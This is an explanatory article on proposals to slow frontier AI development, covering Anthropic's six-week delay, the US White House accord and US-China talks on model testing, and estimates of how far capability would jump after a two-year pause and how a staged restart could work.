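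A company that delays releasing a model can still use it internally. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to protect data for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it shows why Amodei wants the rules to cover internal use. Ya Libnan reports that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop training new models entirely.

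### Making AI cheaper and more reliable

Companies could also put more of their researchers and computing power into the models they already have, as Raffel suggests. They could improve small models, build tools that check a model's answers, and help hospitals or law firms reorganise their work. Most businesses still spend very little on AI, so there is a lot to gain.

Slowing down might help AI developers financially. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that it would, because each new model costs so much more than the last, and that investors would find it easier to see how the developers could make a profit. Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its delay, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because a broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major index.

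Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Nvidia sells AI chips, and it could get fewer orders if companies built fewer new models. But running existing models also takes chips, and businesses have been using far more tokens as prices fall. A shift from building new models to using existing ones more widely would hurt chipmakers less than a collapse in demand for AI.

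This kind of work is hard to separate from capability research, because better methods for small models often improve large ones and cheaper AI labour speeds up AI research. Safer choices include testing models for particular jobs and training people to use them. These would do little to speed up the next frontier model, but they give a developer little advantage over its rivals, so governments or customers may have to pay for them.

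### Why the US government opposes a slowdown

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", though he said its bad elements needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

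AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says US companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. That is a good reason to develop defensive tools before attackers get equally good models, but a weaker reason to push at full speed, because a lead doesn't protect anyone from US companies' own models.

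Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Companies can clearly afford some delays. But in the payoff example, a company that holds back alone makes $3 billion while its rival makes $14 billion, so voluntary delays will probably be short when competition is close.

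The US government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditing and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the accord had agreed to hire an auditor and set up an internal team by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps could expose poor security, but none of them limits how capable a model may become.

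### If rivals keep going

Anthropic's delay shows how much of its lead a company can lose by slowing down alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In his essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

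This makes it hard for the United States to gain an extra year or two by itself. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind. If US companies stopped completely and Chinese progress continued at the same rate, China would catch up in nine months. If US companies went at half speed, China would catch up in 18 months.

Chinese progress might slow too, because followers learn from the leaders' models and methods. The United States can also try to widen its lead. In November, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own. If he is right, chip controls could give the United States time to slow down, but they also give China a reason to build its own supply and could make it less willing to cooperate.

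In September the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

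Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later and agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency said Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither account mentions a limit on capability research. But if the two countries ever wanted one, shared testing methods would help each check that the other was keeping to it.

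### What happens when a pause ends

A long pause could end with a sudden jump in capability. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while nobody trained a larger model, and developers could then use all those improvements at once. Society would have less time to learn from models of intermediate capability, in which people might find problems before they became dangerous.

The table shows the estimated jump after a two-year pause. The estimates use the rates from the discussion of scaling, with chips improving 1.49-fold a year, algorithms improving 2.8-fold and spending growing 3.5-fold, and assume that ECI scores follow the logarithm of effective compute.

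| What keeps growing during the pause | Increase in effective compute | Jump in ECI at the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.2-fold | 4 points |
| Chips and algorithms | 17-fold | 15 points |
| Chips, algorithms and spending on computing | 213-fold | 28 points |

The frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year. Even in the last row, the restart only brings AI to the level it would have reached without the pause, so the world has had two more years to prepare. The danger comes from the speed of the change, which would be greatest if companies kept building data centres and improving their algorithms during the pause.

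The 2026 pauses were too short to test these estimates. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during its delay, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Cheap AI reduces the problem of unused chips, because companies can use them to serve customers. They could still quickly move many of those chips back to training, but they would lose some of the revenue from those customers.

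Governments could also require a gradual restart. Suppose each new model could use at most three times the effective compute of the last one and then had to go through two months of testing. Developers would need three steps, or six months, to use up a 17-fold increase, and five steps, or ten months, for a 213-fold increase. This would work only if regulators could see how much compute each developer was using and stop anyone who skipped a step.
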